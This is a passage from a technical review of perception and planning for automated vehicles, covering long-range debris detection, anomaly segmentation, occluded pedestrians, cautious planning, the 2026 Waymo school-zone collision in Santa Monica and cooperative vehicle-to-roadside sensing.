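Most of the improvement beyond 250 m comes from denoising, a training method that has little to do with distance. The software shifts and resizes the true boxes at random, and the network learns to restore them, so every labelled object provides extra training examples. Denoising added 0.12 to the score beyond 250 m. Magnification, Telescope's main invention, added about 0.03 at that range but lowered the score by 0.08 within 50 m. It also lowered the debris score by 0.05, perhaps because much of the debris lies in the parts of the image that the warp compresses.

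The choice of pretrained image model also mattered. With the same standard detector, two alternatives to the model in the table scored only 0.042 and 0.059 beyond 250 m. FOVEA, an earlier method with learned magnification, scored 0.005, so magnifying distant parts of the image does not guarantee success.

Ewen and colleagues estimate the distances from the height of each box and an average height for its class, given as 0.70 m for people and 0.41 m for debris. Those figures match the last column of a size table in the *TruckDrive* supplement, but height and width seem to be swapped there, since the table makes the average person 1.67 m wide. With the values swapped back, the band "beyond 250 m" would begin at about 600 m for people and 630 m for debris of average height. All the methods were compared on the same bands, so their ranking stands, but the distances do not apply equally to all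 classes.

### How a coarse map erases debris

A system needs three-dimensional detection to determine which lane an object is in and how far away it is, because a box in an image gives neither. Ghilotti and colleagues tested three such detectors on *TruckDrive*, and the table gives their mAP.

| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | Cameras | 0.355 | 0.111 | 0.003 |
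| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 0.301 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and cameras | 0.323 | 0.228 | 0.227 |

Far3D was the best of the three at short range and almost useless beyond 150 m. Ghilotti and colleagues name two features of the set-up as reasons for the poor long-range result. Far3D sorts distances into bins, and to save memory they kept 50 bins while extending the range from 100 to 250 m, which made each bin 5 m deep. Training also used only three-dimensional boxes within 250 m, although the images show objects up to about 1 km away. Even with finer bins, small errors in judging distance from images would still grow quickly with range.

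BEVFusion held up much better, but at long range it beat the lidar-only detector by only 0.004, so its cameras added almost nothing there. The software shrank each camera image to 704 × 256 pixels, which would leave the tyre at 100 m about 5 pixels wide and 1 pixel high. The test therefore shows little about what full-resolution images could add to lidar.

BEVFusion and many other systems place what the sensors detect on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings divided into cells. Doubling the range quadruples the number of cells, so designers who extend the range usually make the cells larger. To fit the planning system UniAD into memory, Ghilotti and colleagues divided an area of 250 × 250 m into 200 × 200 cells, each 1.25 m across. Covering the same area with 0.5 m cells would have required more than six times as many. A tyre lying flat covers about a fifth of a 1.25 m cell, so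 its features mix with those of the road around it. If the mixture looks like road, no later stage can separate them.

Information about height can be lost in the same way. For the two lidar-based detectors, the team enlarged the cells that hold the lidar points from 7.5 to 15 cm wide and from 20 to 84 cm high. One of these cells can contain both the top of the tyre and the road beside it, and networks of this type usually average the points in a cell. Ghilotti and colleagues say that coarse grids erase small debris and lost cargo, which is plausible given the geometry. But they illustrate this with examples, and their three-dimensional detection scores pool all nine object categories, so the size of the loss for debris is unknown.

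Sparse methods store only the places where a sensor has found something, which leaves memory for finer detail. Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, report that such a design achieved a 26.6% higher mAP than existing methods at distances up to 250 m. *ATN3D* (2026) argues for combining lidar and radar early, because fusion on a finished grid can miss fine evidence that is clear only when both sensors contribute. *QSRadar* (2026) links individual radar points to each candidate object instead of summarizing them on a grid. None of these designs helps if the sensors receive no signal from the debris.

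### Adding up evidence over frames

An object too faint to detect in one frame may become detectable over several. Software usually applies a confidence threshold to each frame and then links the surviving detections into a track, so it misses an object that falls below the threshold in every frame. Tracking before detection reverses this order. The software adds up weak evidence along each path the object could have taken, then applies the threshold to the total.

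Suppose an object stands out from the background by twice the noise, as the half-hidden tyre at 300 m did, and the threshold is set at four times the noise to keep false alarms rare. The object crosses the threshold in only 2.3% of frames. If the system requires at least two detections in ten frames, it finds the object about 2% of the time. If it instead adds the ten frames before applying the threshold, random noise is suppressed as much as it would be by averaging over ten times as many pixels. The object then stands out by 6.3 times the noise, and the system finds it 99% of the time.

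The software must add the pixels that the object occupies in each frame. If it tries 1,000 possible paths for each object, there are 1,000 opportunities for a false alarm, so the threshold must rise to about 5.4 times the noise, and detection drops to 82%. Debris is easier to follow than a moving animal because it lies still, so the vehicle's own motion largely determines its path through the image. Collecting ten frames at ten per second also takes a second, during which a vehicle at 120 km/h travels 33 m. Like averaging over pixels, adding frames does not remove tar seams, which look the same in every frame.

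Learned systems often do something similar by combining features from several frames before detecting objects. This can help or hurt, as in the results from *AevaScenes*, the lidar collection with labels up to 400 m. Narasimhan and colleagues trained four detectors with one scan or five, and with or without the speed that their lidar measures at each point. The table gives average precision for TransFusion between 200 and 400 m.

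| Input | Moving vehicles | All pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Five scans | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| One scan with speed | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Five scans with speed | 0.63 | 0.33 |

For moving vehicles, one scan with speed measurements worked better than five scans with or without them. A vehicle at 30 m/s travels 12 m between the first and last of five scans, so its points smear, and the speed measurements apparently did not fully correct for this. Pedestrians move much less in that time and return few points, so the extra scans helped.

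### What Doppler lidar and radar add

Like radar, this lidar measures speed from the Doppler shift, a change in the frequency of the echo. At long range, an object may return only a dozen points, but their common speed sets them apart from the stationary background. With one scan, speed raised the average precision for moving vehicles beyond 200 m by 0.22 to 0.34 in all four detectors. The gain for moving pedestrians depended on the detector. TransFusion reached 0.42, but VoxelNeXt reached only 0.12 and the other two stayed at 0.03 or below.

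Doppler measurements register only motion towards or away from the sensor, so they can miss objects moving across its view. After the software subtracts the vehicle's own speed, a pedestrian crossing the road 200 m ahead at 1.4 m/s has a measured speed of only 2 cm/s when 3 m to the side of the sensor's line of travel. Narasimhan and colleagues also built a simple detector without machine learning, which ignores any point slower than 0.7 m/s. It scored a respectable 0.41 for moving vehicles beyond 200 m, but found almost no pedestrians.

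The benefit for stationary debris would be indirect. Software can use the speeds to remove moving points, then combine the rest from many scans without smears from traffic. Narasimhan and colleagues say this improves identification of road hazards, but they report detection scores only for vehicles and pedestrians.

Radar is a cheaper source of speed measurements, and a camera can supply the detail it lacks. *Horizon3D* (Bang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses both sensors to pick out likely object locations and gather features around each one, then combines those features with a sparse radar map. On TruckScenes, a set of recordings from a truck with labels evaluated up to 150 m, its mAP was 0.241, against 0.225 for SpaRC, the best earlier radar-camera method, and 0.107 for the camera-only Far3D. The three methods differ in much more than their sensors, so the comparison does not isolate radar's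 contribution.

A smaller version of *Horizon3D* scored 0.365 within 25 m and 0.089 between 100 and 150 m. The best of the three radar-camera methods it was compared with scored 0.074 at the longer range. The smaller version's overall score rose from 0.203 to 0.236 with features from past frames, but Bang and colleagues trained it for 48 rounds with past frames and 24 without, so longer training may account for some of the gain.

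These figures can't be compared directly with those from *AevaScenes*, because the classes, distances and matching rules differ. In both, though, the clearest gains are for things that move. *Horizon3D* scored 0.10 higher than SpaRC on pedestrians and 0.17 higher on bicycles, but lower on traffic cones (0.326 against 0.408) and barriers (0.091 against 0.143). Cones and barriers are the closest classes to debris that either project scores.

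## How are obstacles of unknown types detected?

A network can learn to recognise cones and barriers, but a ladder that has fallen off a van usually belongs to none of its classes. Adding a ladder class would help only with ladders, and lost cargo can have any shape. Training can even make the problem worse, because the network learns to treat everything without a label as background. If ladders appear unlabelled in the training images, it learns to ignore them.

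*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,500 camera images from existing driving recordings, with 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that ordinary driving detectors do not learn. Detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8%, and one designed to flag unknown objects also failed to find them reliably. The selection of images made the test harder, because for about 70% of them the team used a detector to discard ordinary objects, and the familiar objects that remained were mainly those the detector had missed.

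### Testing for an upright surface

The method that Pinggera and colleagues published with *Lost and Found* in 2016 detects obstacles without using object classes. It tests whether each small patch of a stereo image looks more like road or more like something standing on it.

For each patch, the software fits two flat surfaces. One may tilt up to 25° from the orientation of the road, the other up to 45° from upright. A surface's position determines its disparity, so each surface predicts where every pixel of the patch should appear in the second image. The software adjusts both surfaces until the predicted and actual brightness match as closely as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain. If σ is the typical size of the noise in those differences, and the noise follows a bell curve, the software reports an obstacle when

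$$\frac{F_{\text{road}} - F_{\text{upright}}}{2\sigma^2} > \ln\gamma$$

where the *F*s are the two sums and γ is the threshold. The left side is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the images are with the upright surface than with the road.

In the earlier example of a 5 cm object at 20 m, the road's disparity grows by 0.14 pixels with each row down the image, while an upright surface's disparity stays constant. Over about 6 rows, this adds up to the 0.8-pixel difference. The method tests each patch separately, so it needs no model of the whole road. Another method, which fitted one road surface to the entire scene, did badly on roads with dips and kinks.

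The dataset contains 112 stereo sequences from 13 street scenes, with 2,104 labelled frames and 37 types of obstacle. (*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, counts 42 types.) The main result was the detection of 5 cm objects at 20 m. Pinggera and colleagues report that, over the whole test set, the method covered an average of about 40% of an obstacle's pixels at a setting that produced three false detections per frame. Each detection is a narrow vertical strip, so one mistake can count several times, but this performance is still far from good enough for a usable warning system.

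The test fails on flat objects because a surface only one or two rows high has almost the same disparities whether it lies flat or stands up. The team excluded objects lower than 5 cm from the results as harmless, and every method tested missed a low piece of square timber. The test also has trouble with objects that lack visible texture. A uniformly black patch matches the second image equally well whether the software assumes a flat or an upright surface, so it makes no decision there. A clean black tyre at night could have this effect.

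*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) combines the geometric test with a neural network that labels each pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background.

| Method on the *Lost and Found* test set | Obstacles detected | False detections per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 55.4% | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 73.8% | 0.10 |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.01 |
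| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.67 |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 0.50 |

The two methods missed different things. In one scene, the geometric method missed two objects 5 cm high at a distance of 42 m, but the network found them. They were less than 3 pixels high in the image. In another scene, the network detected only part of a child on a toy car because it had learned to treat people and vehicles as background. The geometric method detected the rest.

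These rates are generous, since an obstacle counted as detected if just one strip was correct. The training set also included 26 of the 35 test objects. In ordinary driving, the combined system raised one false alarm every 2 km, or about one a minute at 110 km/h.

### Finding pixels that do not fit

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score for how poorly it fits the road scenes that a segmentation network was trained on. The simplest score is one minus the network's confidence in the pixel's most likely class. This score works badly because networks often assign high confidence to objects that were not in their training data.

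The usual benchmarks are SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. SegmentMeIfYouCan's Obstacle Track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles on roads. Fishyscapes includes a subset of *Lost and Found*. Both benchmarks report average precision over pixels and a false-alarm rate, which *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines as the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. On the Obstacle Track, the simple confidence score has an average precision of 0.157 and a false-alarm rate of 16.6%.

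Many newer methods train on driving scenes with unrelated objects pasted in. One of them, RbA, scored 0.879 without such training and 0.951 with it, and its false-alarm rate fell from 3.3% to 0.08%. Shoeb and colleagues worry that networks may learn to spot the kinds of objects pasted into the training scenes and do worse on new kinds.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, use no pasted objects. They start from DINOv3, an image model pretrained without labels, which produces a list of numbers *z* describing each block of the image. SAFe learns how likely each *z* is for each known class *y*, such as road or car, and computes

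$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is how common the class is. A low *p*(*z*) marks a possible anomaly. Another model, SAM 3, outlines objects so that all pixels in an outline share a similar score. Finally, the software gives the lowest possible score to anything SAM 3 identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

The table compares SAFe with PixOOD (an earlier method that also uses a pretrained image model), *OoDDINO* (2025) and the method from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). The percentages are false-alarm rates.

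| Method | Obstacle Track | | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 0.955 | 0.04% | 0.813 | 11.0% |
| OoDDINO | 0.945 | 0.05% | 0.931 | 0.06% |
| LARAD | 0.906 | 0.07% | 0.778 | 11.6% |
| PixOOD | 0.889 | 0.3% | 0.406 or 0.936 | 8.9% or 0.5% |

PixOOD has two entries for Fishyscapes because Delić and colleagues report a lower score than Mu and colleagues. The gap makes the Fishyscapes ranking hard to trust, though it may arise because the two groups cite different versions of the method.

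The evaluated road area of an Obstacle Track image has about 810,000 pixels, so at a false-positive rate of 0.04%, SAFe wrongly flags about 320 pixels per image. That is more than the tyre at 100 m covers in the earlier example of a high-resolution camera. Most obstacles in the benchmark are larger, at about 2,000 pixels each, so roughly seven out of eight flagged pixels are correct at this threshold.

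SAFe's road-clearing step may erase small obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it raised average precision from 0.772 to 0.813, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 6.7% to 11.0%, probably because SAM 3 labelled some small obstacles as road. Once those pixels have the lowest score, detecting them requires a threshold so low that it also flags large parts of the real road.

Pixel-level scores also favour large obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues therefore score whole objects too, using F1, which falls with both misses and false detections. RbA scores 0.951 on pixels but has an F1 of only 0.574, about what a detector would score if it missed 43% of obstacles and 43% of its detections were false. The best method in their comparison reached an F1 of 0.784. Strict overlap requirements lower these F1 scores, as they do for any small object.

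A detection method that performs almost perfectly on one benchmark can do much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Delić and colleagues also tested on the video images from *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), using networks trained on a different dataset, Cityscapes. RbA's false-alarm rate on road obstacles was 88%. SAFe's was 4.8%, still more than a hundred times its rate on the Obstacle Track.

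SAFe is also far too slow for use in driving. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 110 km/h travels 235 m in that time. LARAD processes about 14 images a second on a consumer card.

### Manhole covers and misplaced cones

A method that flags unusual appearance will also flag harmless things. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, found false alarms on manhole covers, lane markings and shadows. Their software estimates depth from a single image and drops any candidate whose depth matches that of the ring of road around it. On one set of obstacle videos, this raised the whole-object score from 0.23 to 0.34. The depth check can also drop flat debris, which they argue is usually less dangerous.

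Discarding every candidate smaller than 200 pixels gave a bigger improvement, from 0.03 to 0.23. But with the *Lost and Found* camera, a tyre lying flat covers fewer than 200 pixels beyond about 59 m, so this filter would delete it until a car travelling at 110 km/h was too close to stop.

Mu and colleagues point out that a detector that relies on unusual texture may ignore a traffic cone lying in the lane, because cones look familiar and are harmless at the roadside. They moved objects from the background of driving scenes onto the road and trained the detector LARAD on more than 6,000 such images. This raised average precision from 0.921 to 0.941 on RoadAnomaly, a small set of images of unusual objects. LARAD still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies. Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on layout makes LARAD less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

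### Is the space filled?

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the vehicle into small boxes and estimates whether each one is filled. A planner can then avoid a filled box in its path without knowing what is in it, much as recommended in the train study with generic cubes. The correct answers used in training usually come from lidar points collected over many scans.

Many occupancy networks also assign a class to each box, and they learn from data in which unusual objects are rare, so they can still label a ladder as road. *ProOOD* (2026) attempts to add detection of unknown objects to occupancy prediction. Large boxes can also erase low debris, as coarse grid cells do.

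Newer systems also predict how the contents of each box move. In examples from *SelectOccFlow* (2026), its method preserves objects in artificially fogged, darkened or blurred images better than rival methods do. But the examples feature movable objects, such as other road users, so they provide little evidence about debris.

In lidar tests, very few points fall on unknown objects. *ReinSeg* (2026) looks for unknown objects in lidar scans with help from cameras. Its evaluation used 1,960 scans with about 194 million points within 50 m, of which only 87,499, or about 45 per scan, belonged to unknown objects. A detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the ordinary points would produce more than two false detections for every point on an unknown object.

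### Describing a hazard in words

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from images paired with text, so a user can search for "ladder" or "debris" without training the detector on a new class. The network turns the words and each part of the image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. According to Mu and colleagues, OoDDINO uses such a detector, which may contribute to its high Fishyscapes score. They also warn that such methods are slow because they run several large models in sequence. S2M, which also passes suspicious areas to a large model, processes fewer than four images a second.

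Text has helped other anomaly detectors too. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that matching image features to text raised average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 0.460 to 0.695. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 0.750 with text prompts for unknown objects. Both scores are well below OoDDINO's 0.931.

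A simpler use is to score the whole scene. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a system that compares each dashcam frame with a phrase such as "hazard on the road" and produces a single number, fast enough for real-time use. The test used about 34,000 frames with hazards and as many without. The number does not include the hazard's location, so the car could use it to decide to slow down but not to choose a lane. Small objects are a particular worry because, if the software shrinks the frame to 336 pixels across, a common size for such models, the tyre at 100 m is about 2 pixels wide.

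Larger vision-language models can answer questions about an image in sentences. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three openly available models on 500 road images from Bangladesh and found that recognising a broad type of hazard did not guarantee reliable judgement of details such as its timing or the right response. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), on warning drivers about potholes, notes that nearly all strong results come from very large or cloud-hosted models, whereas a vehicle needs an answer from its own computer within a predictable time. For now, these models are better suited to checking an object already flagged as suspicious than to finding a small one.

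### Staged obstacles and real ones

Researchers placed the *Lost and Found* obstacles on roads around Stuttgart, typically in housing areas, car parks and industrial estates. Images of staged scenes like these are good evidence of whether a system can detect an object of a given size and contrast, because they were taken with a real camera. They are weaker evidence of whether it can detect motorway debris, because a box that a truck has run over looks different from an intact one, and a network trained on staged scenes may learn patterns in how people arranged them.

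The objects in *CODA* were on the road by chance, but most are cones, barriers and other traffic equipment. The software that searched the recordings also removed lidar points at ground level, partly to exclude objects such as tin cans and small branches, which Li and colleagues considered insignificant. The same step could remove a flattened tyre. The low recall on *CODA* therefore suggests that detectors often miss unfamiliar objects in general, but it does not measure how well they detect small debris.

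*CODA* also shows how unusual the benchmark images are. Only about 0.1% of the million scenes in the largest of its three sources were selected, while every image on the Obstacle Track contains an obstacle. If one image in a thousand contains a hazard, and a detector finds every hazard but raises a false alarm in 1% of images without one, about ten of every eleven images it flags are false alarms.

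## What can be done about hazards hidden behind other objects?

A detector may be able to recognize a pedestrian behind a parked car from just the head and shoulders. But if a child is crouching out of sight behind the car, sensors that need a direct line of sight receive no signal from the child. The machine can then only drive as though someone might be there or get information from another source.

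### Partly hidden pedestrians

Networks can learn to recognise people from the parts that are visible. Some have separate detectors for heads, torsos and legs, so that one hidden part does not prevent them from detecting the others. Developers can also black out random patches of the training images, which stops a network from relying on the whole outline.

Detectors can also miss people in crowds. A detector usually draws several boxes around each person, and a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes any others that overlap it heavily. When one pedestrian stands half behind another, this step can delete the second person's box as a duplicate.

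Even when a detector finds the visible part of an object, the system needs the whole shape. A camera can estimate distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road. Suppose a parked car hides everything below 68 cm on a pedestrian 20 m away, and the camera is 1.5 m above the road. Software that took the lowest visible point for the feet would place the pedestrian 37 m away. Many networks are therefore trained to draw a box around the full body, including the hidden part. They guess the hidden part from typical proportions, so it may be wrong for a child or someone bending down. Lidar avoids this error because it measures the distance to the visible part directly.

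Detectors miss far more pedestrians when much of the body is hidden. On CityPersons, a widely used set of street images, the 2019 detector CSP missed about 7% of pedestrians who were at least 90% visible, 10% of those who were 10 to 35% hidden, and 49% of those who were more than 35% hidden. These figures are averages over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. Newer detectors miss fewer people in every group, but they still miss heavily hidden pedestrians several times as often as visible ones.

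If a pedestrian was visible before a van blocked the view, a tracking program can keep them on its map and estimate where they have gone. The estimate soon becomes vague, because after two seconds someone walking at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 2.8 m of their last known position. Keeping the track too long makes the car brake for someone who has walked away, but dropping it too soon means the car no longer accounts for someone who is still nearby.

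### Planning for someone who may not be there

When the machine has never seen the person, its planner can plan for hypothetical road users. It marks the parts of the surroundings that the sensors can't see, places an imaginary pedestrian or vehicle at the edge of each hidden area, where one would appear with the least warning, and calculates everywhere that road user could go in the next few seconds. The planner accepts a route only if the car could still stop in time.

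The stopping-distance formula from earlier shows what this requires. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s².

| Pedestrian appears at | Highest speed that allows a stop | Impact speed from 30 km/h | Impact speed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21 km/h | 27 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | No impact | 43 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h | No impact | 29 km/h |
| 20 m | 52 km/h | No impact | No impact |

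If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers 7 metres before its brakes take effect and slows by only 7 km/h over the last 3 metres. At 33 km/h, it would stop just in time. Better detection can't make up for this difference, because the system in this example already detects the pedestrian at once.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates the same problem at the crest of a hill, where the road hides a stationary car. It compares three versions of one planner. The first considers only what the sensors can detect. The second adds a safety filter that intervenes when a route could lead to a collision with a hidden object. The filter can prevent a crash at the last moment, but it does so by overriding a plan that was too fast to begin with. The third version slows down before the crest, so the filter never has to intervene, and the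 vehicle stops in time when the car comes into view.

Planners can avoid some unnecessary braking by keeping track of which areas were recently seen to be empty. If the area behind a van was visible and empty a second ago, anyone there now must have entered since, and a person walking can't have gone far. Several of the methods cited in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) track hidden areas over time in this way.

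### How much caution is usable?

A planner that prepared for every possible pedestrian would barely move on a street lined with parked cars. Suppose a gap *g* separates the parked cars from the path of the moving car, and a pedestrian steps out at speed *u*. The pedestrian is visible for *g*/*u* seconds before entering the path. A car that is close enough will have passed by then, and a car further away has to stop. To rule out a frontal collision at every distance, the car's speed must satisfy

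$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{u} - t\right)$$

where *a* is the braking deceleration and *t* the reaction time. With a gap of 1 m and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the limit is 12 km/h. A 500 m street would then take almost two and a half minutes, compared with 36 seconds at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, the warning time is shorter than the reaction time and no speed is low enough.

A vehicle's position can matter as much as its speed. Widening the gap between the vehicle and the object from 1 m to 1.5 m raises the maximum safe speed from 12 to 33 km/h if the hidden hazard is a walking pedestrian. Where there is no room to move over, the designer has to accept some risk. The designer might base the planner's speed on people walking unless there is a school nearby, or allow a small chance of a low-speed impact.

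*OnCue* (2026) tests planners with different levels of caution in simulations with hidden pedestrians. The table gives collision rates for three versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's speed from the gap ahead. In the "reactive" tests, a planner can avoid the pedestrian by responding promptly, while in the "anticipatory" tests it needs to slow down beforehand. The "visible" columns give results for the same tests with nothing blocking the planner's view.

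| Planner | Reactive, hidden | Reactive, visible | Anticipatory, hidden | Anticipatory, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 29% | 5% | 88% | 31% |
| Occlusion-aware | 2% | 5% | 25% | 31% |
| Conservative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The occlusion-aware planner did slightly better when its view of the pedestrian was blocked, presumably because the blocked view made it slow down. But the difference was only two of the 59 reactive tests and one of the 16 anticipatory ones. Occlusion was not the main problem for LatentDriver, a planner that learned from driving data. It hit the pedestrian in 58% of the reactive tests with the view blocked and 56% with it open.

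The conservative planner avoided every collision partly because of timing. In these tests the pedestrian set off at a fixed time, so a slow car may have arrived after the pedestrian had crossed. When the pedestrian instead set off as the car reached a certain position and speed, the conservative planner had two collisions in each group of tests. A planner that never moved would also have a collision rate of 0%, because collision rates don't measure the downsides of caution.

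### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. With nobody on board, it then turned left and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The weather was clear and the road dry.

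The girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not need transport to hospital.

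NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the road safety regulator's own investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which had video from the car and a school surveillance camera, describes it as stopped in the queue. Either way, there were signs that children might step out: NHTSA says it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026) quotes a police statement that the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard.

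Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the company's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut lists 6 mph. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the car and the human driver both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later. A machine could plausibly have that advantage, and it matters because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

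The main criticism of this comparison is that it begins too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, points out that Waymo's model of an attentive human covers the response to a visible conflict but not whether the driver should have slowed down beforehand. He argues that a child stepping out between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event that a careful driver prepares for. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, calls for Waymo to release the video.

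Waymo's own figures partly support this criticism. Under constant braking, the distance covered is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph. Since 17² − 6² is 253, or 15.9², a car braking equally hard from just under 16 mph would have stopped in the same distance. So a car doing 15 mph would probably not have hit the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. The human driver in Waymo's comparison, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s², would have stopped just in time from 14 mph. The speeds are rounded and the margins small, but approaching only 2 or 3 mph slower could have made more difference than faster reactions did.

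The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This doesn't follow from the published facts, because the NTSB does not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone, and a car leaving that zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 9 m by accelerating gently.

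Others have defended the car's performance. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, notes that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster impact would have been much worse. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February that the company had "mitigated harm" (The Washington Times, 2026). His *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) for the same hearing puts Waymo's rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth of that of human drivers on comparable roads. Even if that figure is right, it is an average and doesn't show whether this car should have approached the queue more slowly.

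Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model of a careful human driver, called ReD, which it says can also represent drivers who anticipate risks. That would answer Koopman's objection in principle. However, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the research behind ReD, tested the model on three conflicts between vehicles: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane and a car failing to give way. None involved a pedestrian emerging from a hidden area, and Waymo did not apply ReD to the Santa Monica crash in its announcement.

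In September 2026, the NTSB said it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near the school, including whether it kept to speed limits. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) covers a separate NHTSA query that began in November and involves 2,895 vehicles.

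### Sharing views between vehicles and roadside sensors

The school's surveillance camera recorded the girl crossing, but it had no link to the car. Cooperative perception would link vehicles and roadside sensors so that they could share what they detect.

In *TruckV2X*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) used 64 simulated traffic scenes to study how much this could help around trucks. For a nearby automated car, a truck typically hid 10 to 30 objects within 120 m. The trailer also hid objects from sensors on the tractor unit that pulls it, usually up to 10, but 20 to 30 during turns. For objects hidden from a vehicle or roadside sensor, the table shows the share that a partner could detect.

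| View blocked for | Partner | Hidden objects recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | Over 80% in most cases |
| Car | Roadside sensor | Mostly 40–60% |
| Truck | Roadside sensor | Mostly 40–60% |
| Truck | Car | Mostly 20–40% |
| Roadside sensor | Car | Mostly below 40% |

The truck helps the car so much because it can see most of what it hides from the car. The benefit drops quickly with distance, and in most of the best cases the two vehicles were within 50 m of each other. Xie and colleagues describe these rates as a theoretical upper bound. Real systems would lose some of the gain to late messages and position errors, which *V2X-ViT* (2022) identifies as common problems in shared perception.

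If a message arrives 0.3 seconds late, a child running at 3 m/s has moved almost a metre. Software can correct for some of this if the message includes the time and the child's speed, but children change direction. Position errors have a similar effect. If a truck misjudges its own heading by one degree, it reports a pedestrian 50 m away almost 90 cm to one side, which may be enough to show someone in the lane as standing on the kerb, or the reverse.

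Designers also have to decide how far a car should trust the messages it receives. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that the sender's sensors were working. A false report of a pedestrian could make the car brake for no reason, while a false report that the road is clear could be more dangerous if the car sped up because of it. A cautious designer might let messages slow the car down but never speed it up. The car would get earlier warnings, but it would still have to drive slowly past parked vans.

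Adoption is probably the biggest obstacle. Two vehicles can share data only if both have compatible equipment. If 10% of vehicles have it and they mix at random, 1% of encounters between two vehicles benefit. At 50% adoption, 25% do. A roadside sensor helps every equipped car that passes, so it is a better first investment at places with a known risk, such as school entrances. However, someone has to pay for and maintain each sensor, and the *TruckV2X* results suggest that a roadside sensor would leave about half of the hidden objects undetected.

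### Seeing around corners with reflections

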